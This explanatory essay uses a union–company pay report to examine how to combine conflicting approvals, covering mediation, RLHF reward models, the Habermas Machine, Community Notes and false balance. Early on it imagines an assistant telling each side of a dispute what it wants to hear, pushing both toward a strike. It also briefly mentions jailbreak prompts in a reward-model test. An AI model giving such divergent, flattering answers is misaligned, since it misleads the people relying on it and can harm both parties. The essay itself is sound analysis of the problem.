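The union and the company may never agree on a rule for combining their approvals, but they still have to negotiate from one report. They need a common standard because the report has to serve them both and its author has to judge between them.

If each side could have its own report, most of the difficulty would go away. The rise could be called fair in the union's report and unfair in the company's. Both reports might be useful as briefings, but if a union negotiator quoted hers at the table, the managers would have no reason to accept it. With a single report, each side can hold the other to the report's findings, and both can complain to the same author.

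The same goes for an AI system's answers. A machinist and a manager who each ask a chatbot to help them prepare don't need the same answer, but they do if they ask together or if the company copies the reply into the minutes. Separate answers can also do damage when nobody compares them. Suppose both sides rely on one assistant, which tells the union that the company is bluffing and tells the company that the union won't strike. Both may then refuse to compromise, which could lead to a strike that neither wanted.

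### The one-text procedure

Mediators have a method for writing a single document with people who disagree. Simmons, in *A History of Roger Fisher’s Single Negotiating Text*, credits it to Fisher, co-author of the negotiation manual *Getting to Yes*, and describes how President Carter used it at Camp David in 1978 to broker peace between Israel and Egypt. The main rule, according to *Overview of the One-Text Procedure*, a handout for organisers, is that one person or team does all the drafting and everyone else only says how and why the current draft is unacceptable.

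Suppose the first draft of the pay report says that the rise is fair because wages have lost buying power and the company can afford to restore it. The managers object that the draft leaves out what other firms pay, and that "can afford" makes new machinery sound like a luxury. The author adds a paragraph about both. The union then complains that the report has more about machines than about the machinists' bills. In the third draft, she shortens that paragraph and replaces "can afford" with a statement that the company would still make a profit, though a smaller one than last year's. The managers accept that sentence but still reject the verdict.

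The procedure has two advantages over a vote. Critics give reasons, so the drafter learns what to change, and they can attack a draft without conceding anything. But a mediator can keep changing the proposal until both sides accept it, for example by spreading the rise over two years, whereas the pay report's author has to judge the rise as it stands.

### What the parties' approval can judge

The union's members and the managers are the best judges of some features of the text. If the machinists find a phrase insulting, the author has good reason to change it, whatever she meant by it. They can also tell her when an argument they care about is in a footnote. Whether the text is acceptable to them depends only on whether they accept it, so something very like simple subjectivism is true on that question.

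Their approval is a much poorer guide to accuracy. Suppose the figure for the going rate is wrong because it comes from a survey that missed the best-paying factory in the area. Both sides may still approve of it because neither knows about the omission.

Omissions are harder to catch. Each side will usually notice if the author leaves out something that helps its case, but neither has much reason to mention an omission that suits them both. The author might write that the company could fund the rise by paying less into the pension fund, without saying how this would affect the pensioners. Both sides could be happy with that sentence, and the pensioners, who might object to it, have not seen the draft.

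When the union and the company both approve of a draft, the author learns that they can work with it. She still has to check the figures and find out who else the proposal affects.

### Training on pooled ratings

Chatbot developers often rely on people's approval without asking for their reasons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people say which of two answers they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score, and then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The standard method treats the comparisons as if they all came from one person, although they come from many.

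Suppose 100 raters compare three answers to the question of whether the pay rise is fair:

- **A** says that it is fair because it restores the machinists' buying power.
- **B** says that it is not fair because the company already pays the going rate.
- **C** says that the rise is fair by the cost of living but not by the going rate, and explains what each standard leaves out.

The 55 raters from the union rank the answers A, C, B, and the 45 from the company rank them B, C, A. The middle column shows each answer's total under a Borda count, which gives 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third. The right-hand column shows the totals if the union had 45 raters and the company had 55.

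| Answer | 55 union, 45 company | 45 union, 55 company |
|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 90 |
| C | 100 | 100 |
| B | 90 | 110 |

The winner changes from A to B because the developer replaced ten union raters with ten company raters, although nobody changed their mind about pay. C is the only answer that no one ranks last, but it can never win outright. It always gets 100 points, and either A or B gets more unless the two sides have equal numbers of raters, in which case all three tie.

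*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, the standard way of training a chatbot's reward model puts answers in the same order as the Borda count, because both depend on how often an answer wins. Here A wins 55 per cent of its comparisons with each rival, and the best-fitting reward model scores A at about 0.13, C at 0 and B at about −0.13. A hundred people who hardly cared which answer they got, but leaned slightly towards A, could produce the same scores. So the scores don't show that the raters are bitterly divided, and a chatbot that always gives the highest-scoring answer will give A to everyone.

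Siththaranjan and colleagues call the missing information hidden context. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise American students about college, and most of its users come from families with high incomes. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose that 80 per cent of users are well off and each lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing the information, while the others each gain 10. Mentioning the grant then gives users an average gain of 1.2 units, but users prefer the answer without it in four comparisons out of five. No method can always recover these averages from comparisons alone, however many it has.

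As in other Borda counts, raters can benefit from lying about their rankings. If the 45 company raters falsely put C first and B second, C gets 145 points and beats A, which they like less. If the union's raters expect this, they can falsely put C last. A then wins again, with 110 points to B's 100 and C's 90.

As a partial remedy, the same researchers estimated a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless. They also used "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1 per cent of these prompts. When the researchers used the bottom of each range as the answer's score, the best version of their method did so for 13.4 per cent. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was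 66.2 per cent, compared with 68.2 per cent for the standard model.

The same approach would favour C in the pay dispute, because nobody thinks C is the worst answer. But judging an answer by its lowest rating is itself a choice of standard, much like ranking options by how well off they leave the worst-off party. It also gives a lot of power to a few hostile raters.

### What followed

Researchers now discuss the choice of standard more openly. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats training as a series of decisions about how to collect judgements, combine them, extend them to new cases and turn them into behaviour. Some of the methods it covers estimate each user's preferences from a few ratings. These methods suit a chatbot with one user at a time, but they would give the union and the company separate answers, and the two sides need a shared one to negotiate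 from.

A developer who wants one answer for everybody might choose whatever gives the highest average satisfaction across different types of user. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses work by Shirali and colleagues on when this is the best single policy. Finding that policy may require knowing who gave which rating, which developers often don't know. Averaging also gives everyone equal weight, which was the disputed assumption in Harsanyi's argument.

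Pluralistic alignment tries to make AI systems reflect a variety of human values instead of averaging them. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) describes several versions. A system can keep to the range of views that people consider reasonable, and C comes close to doing this in a single answer. A system can instead match the distribution of opinion, which here would mean giving A to 55% of users and B to 45%. That might be useful for predicting a survey, but a negotiator and a manager could get different answers by chance. Or a system can let users choose a perspective, but the two sides would then have to agree on one.

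### Text that several sides endorse

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI system that works rather like a one-text drafter. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. One language model writes many candidate statements, and a second predicts how each member of a group would rank them. A voting rule then combines the predicted rankings to pick the statements the group sees.

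In a typical session, five people in the UK privately wrote short opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They ranked the system's first drafts, wrote criticisms of the winner, and ranked a set of revised drafts. They then chose between the best first draft and the best revision. Across three sets of groups, participants preferred the revision 64 to 68 per cent of the time.

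The researchers also compared the system with human mediators. In each of 75 groups of six, one member wrote a rival statement and earned a bonus if the group preferred it. Participants preferred the system's statements 56 per cent of the time, a modest lead over people who weren't professional mediators. The system was also faster, taking seconds rather than minutes.

The groups also became less divided. The gap between the majority and minority shares on a question widened by about eight percentage points on average, and in one set of groups unanimity rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions showed no such change.

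The minority made up 29 per cent of a group on average. The researchers measured where each text fell between the two positions and estimated that minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first drafts and 0.36 in the revisions. So criticism seems to have helped the minority, as it should in a one-text procedure. But support grew more often for the majority's position (in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds) than for the minority's (in 20 to 26 per cent).

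The minority has to rely on its own criticisms and on the system to write drafts that both sides like, because its influence doesn't come from the voting rule. The researchers chose a rule that near-identical drafts can't distort, which is an advantage over the Borda count. In the pay example, suppose someone adds a slightly worse copy of C, which everybody ranks just below C. Under the Borda count, with 3 points for a first place, C now gets 200 points and beats A, which gets 165. The follow-up essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* mentions the Schulze method as a suitable rule. It would choose A with or without the copy, because 55 of the 100 raters prefer A to each of its rivals.

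*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) notes that the minority had influence in the experiment only on average. The paper proposes a voting rule that guarantees this influence by letting minority groups avoid the statements they disagree with most. In a crude version for the pay dispute, each side could strike out the answer it liked least. The union would strike out B and the company A, leaving C.

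The experiment's main tests assume that a good statement is one that the group's members endorse. A separate panel of 155 people found the system's statements clearer and more informative than the human ones, but didn't rate them significantly better as fair summaries or at including the minority's view. The system doesn't check facts, as Tessler and colleagues acknowledge. If both sides believed the faulty wage survey, the system could write a clear statement that repeated the survey's error and that both sides endorsed.

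### Ranking by agreement across opposed groups

Bridging-based ranking ranks items highly when people on different sides of a divide approve of them. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), which reports work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, describes perhaps the simplest method, which scores each statement by the lowest rate of agreement in any group. Suppose 90 per cent of union raters and 10 per cent of company raters agree with statement A, the figures are reversed for B, and 60 per cent of union raters and 55 per cent of company raters agree with C. A and B then score 10, and C scores 55. The number of raters in each group does not affect the scores, but somebody has to decide in advance what the groups are.

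Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, infers people's viewpoints from their ratings instead. Users write notes to correct misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the algorithm when the network was still called Twitter. It counts a "helpful" rating as 1 and an "unhelpful" one as 0, and predicts each rating as

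μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

Here μ is the general tendency to call notes helpful and *i*ᵤ is how lenient this rater is. The rater's viewpoint is *f*ᵤ and the note's slant is *f*ₙ, so their product is positive when rater and note lean the same way. The last term, *i*ₙ, is the note's helpfulness once the algorithm has allowed for viewpoint. In the original version, X publishes a note if *i*ₙ is at least 0.40 and labels it unhelpful if *i*ₙ is −0.08 or less. Notes in between need more ratings.

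Suppose A and C are notes on a post about the pay dispute. Earlier ratings give μ = 0.5 and viewpoints of +1 for union raters and −1 for company raters, and no rater is especially lenient.

1. Every union rater calls A helpful and every company rater calls it unhelpful. An *i*ₙ of 0 and a slant of 0.5 fit this perfectly, since 0.5 + 0.5 is 1 and 0.5 − 0.5 is 0. A therefore scores 0, whether the union supplies 55 raters or 45.
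2. Everyone calls C helpful. Now an *i*ₙ of 0.5 and no slant fit best, so X publishes C.
3. Only five union raters have seen A, and all of them call it helpful. The algorithm could put this down to helpfulness or to slant. It penalises large values of *i*ₙ five times as heavily as large values of *f*ₙ, so it puts *i*ₙ at about 0.08 and the slant at about 0.41. A needs support from company raters before X will publish it.

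Wojcik and colleagues surveyed Twitter users in April 2022 to evaluate the notes that the algorithm selected. Nearly 80 per cent of Democrats and close to half of Republicans found them helpful. People who saw a note were about 26 per cent less likely to agree with the post it corrected. Judging notes by whether readers find them helpful makes readers' approval the standard. The drop in agreement counts in the notes' favour only if we assume they are right, because a persuasive but false note on a true post would lower agreement just as much.

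The algorithm also places everyone on a single line. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second division, largely independent of the left-right one, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5 per cent of those that divided people least on the second dimension and 11.7 per cent of those that divided them most. Some of the most divisive notes may have been worse, and the paper leaves open whether X should publish them. But somebody has to decide which divisions a note must bridge. A pay report that the union and the company both liked might still divide older machinists from younger ones.

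Raters can also organise. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a note that refuted a baseless claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and gained "helpful" status within about three hours. The account that posted the claim then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram followers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note had lost that status. Other ratings may have contributed, but the note's accuracy had not changed.

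### Standards for a role

Another approach is to agree on what a good text of this kind should do before anyone sees a draft. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), argue that people's preferences derive from their values and reasons, so developers shouldn't treat preferences as basic. They propose that AI systems meet standards suited to a role, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those standards. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) explains that, on this view, a rater who compares two answers is judging which is better of its kind, not revealing what the eventual users want.

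If so, the wording of the question matters. A union member may agree with A and still think that C is the better report. The union and the company could agree, for instance, that a good report

- gives the source of every figure;
- says which standard of fairness its verdict relies on, and what verdict the rival standard would give;
- puts each side's case in words which that side accepts;
- describes the effects on people outside the negotiation.

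A manager who hates the verdict and a machinist who likes it can both check the report against this list without sharing any deeper values. In *Societal and technological progress* (2025), Leibo and colleagues compare society to a patchwork quilt of communities with different norms, held together by conventions and institutions. On their account, people can cooperate under such rules while privately disagreeing with them.

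The negotiation could still fail. Once the managers realise that one requirement will probably lead to a verdict of "fair", they may fight it as hard as the verdict itself. The stronger side may also get the standards it wants. And the list above doesn't tell the author how much weight to give the cost of living, so two authors could both follow it and still disagree about whether the rise is fair.

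### Equal treatment and false balance

A report can treat two sides equally and still mislead its readers, a mistake known as false balance. Suppose the official figures put inflation at 6 per cent and one manager insists, with no evidence, that it was 2. An author who writes that estimates vary, or splits the difference at 4, gives the manager's guess credibility it doesn't deserve. The mistake is easy to make when both sides have to approve the text, because the manager will probably prefer the vaguer sentence.

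An AI developer could face the same problem when testing a chatbot for political even-handedness. One natural test is to ask for the best case for the pay rise, then for the best case against it, and compare the answers for length, quality of argument and willingness to help. This assumes that the two requests deserve equal treatment, which seems right for the pay rise. But if the tester asked for evidence that inflation was 6 per cent and then for evidence that it was 2 per cent, two equally confident answers would be a failure.

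On evaluative questions, the parties may disagree about whether a balance is false. A realist will say that a text which gives equal space to torturing dogs and leaving them alone misrepresents how good each is. An expressivist can't object on quite that ground, but can still disapprove of the text and refuse to write it. *Position* argues that developers should put a "non-negotiable objective floor" beneath people's preferences, and accepts that this would rule out a great many preferences people actually have. The union and the company could easily agree on a floor that excluded invented figures. But if the union wanted it to exclude wages that fall behind prices, the original dispute would resume.

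### People who never saw the draft

Each of these remedies gives most weight to the people who take part. In a follow-up essay, Tessler and colleagues note that political deliberation can affect far more people than those who deliberate. One answer is to include more of the people affected. The essay describes 1,000 residents at 100 tables of ten, with the system looking for common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. This could work well, but a minority view could win, as can happen in elections. If every stage simply followed a six-to-four majority, the support of 216 residents could be enough, provided that they sat at the right tables.

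Hodel and Kotut (2025) go much further in *AI Has No Rights*, proposing that AI systems should affect only people who have explicitly approved of them, whether or not those people use the systems. Anyone affected without having approved could complain, and the operator might have to change the system, limit whom it affects or offer several systems with different values. They admit that this ideal is infeasible in practice, but think that a single system that suits everyone is infeasible too.

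In their example, a teacher wants to use a chatbot in class and some parents object to its political values. The school could add a second chatbot from another company, which would work well when pupils are looking things up. But if the teacher also uses the chatbot to grade essays, each essay still needs one mark, and the two chatbots may disagree about it.

For the pay report, the author could send the draft to the pensioners for criticism. Apprentices the company hasn't yet hired can't read a draft, so somebody would have to speak for them. If every group had to approve the report, any one of them could block it, but asking for objections and answering them in the text would still give outsiders some influence.

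### Agreement on bland text

The easiest way to win everyone's approval is to say very little. Suppose the raters in the pay example had a fourth answer, D, which says that pay should be fair to workers and sustainable for the business. Nobody would object to it, so it would do well in any system that rewards agreement across groups, but it would be useless to the negotiators. Tessler and colleagues warn in their essay that seeking endorsement from very large groups "might lead to short, bland statements that say little of substance", although the statements in their small groups were informative.

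*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in deliberation, and that even Habermas didn't think deliberation should aim at consensus. An alternative is to show people where they disagree. According to *Habermolt* (2026), the online platform Pol.is does this by having participants vote on statements and grouping those who vote alike, instead of writing one statement for all of them. But the union and the company already know where they disagree, so this approach wouldn't help them much.

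Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement they don't fully agree with because they think the process was fair. The 2026 version of their essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, adds that the system's statements are proposals that people can criticise, revise or reject. These replies answer part of the objection, but a fair process can still produce an empty statement.

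The author could check whether a draft is empty by asking each side separately what it implies about a rise of 6 per cent. If the union reads D as supporting the rise and the company reads it as opposing it, they have agreed only on the wording. C would pass this check, because both sides would read it the same way. But C leaves open which of its two standards should decide the matter. If the author has to give a verdict, she must choose between them or find another standard and defend it, and at least one side will probably disapprove of the verdict however carefully she words it.
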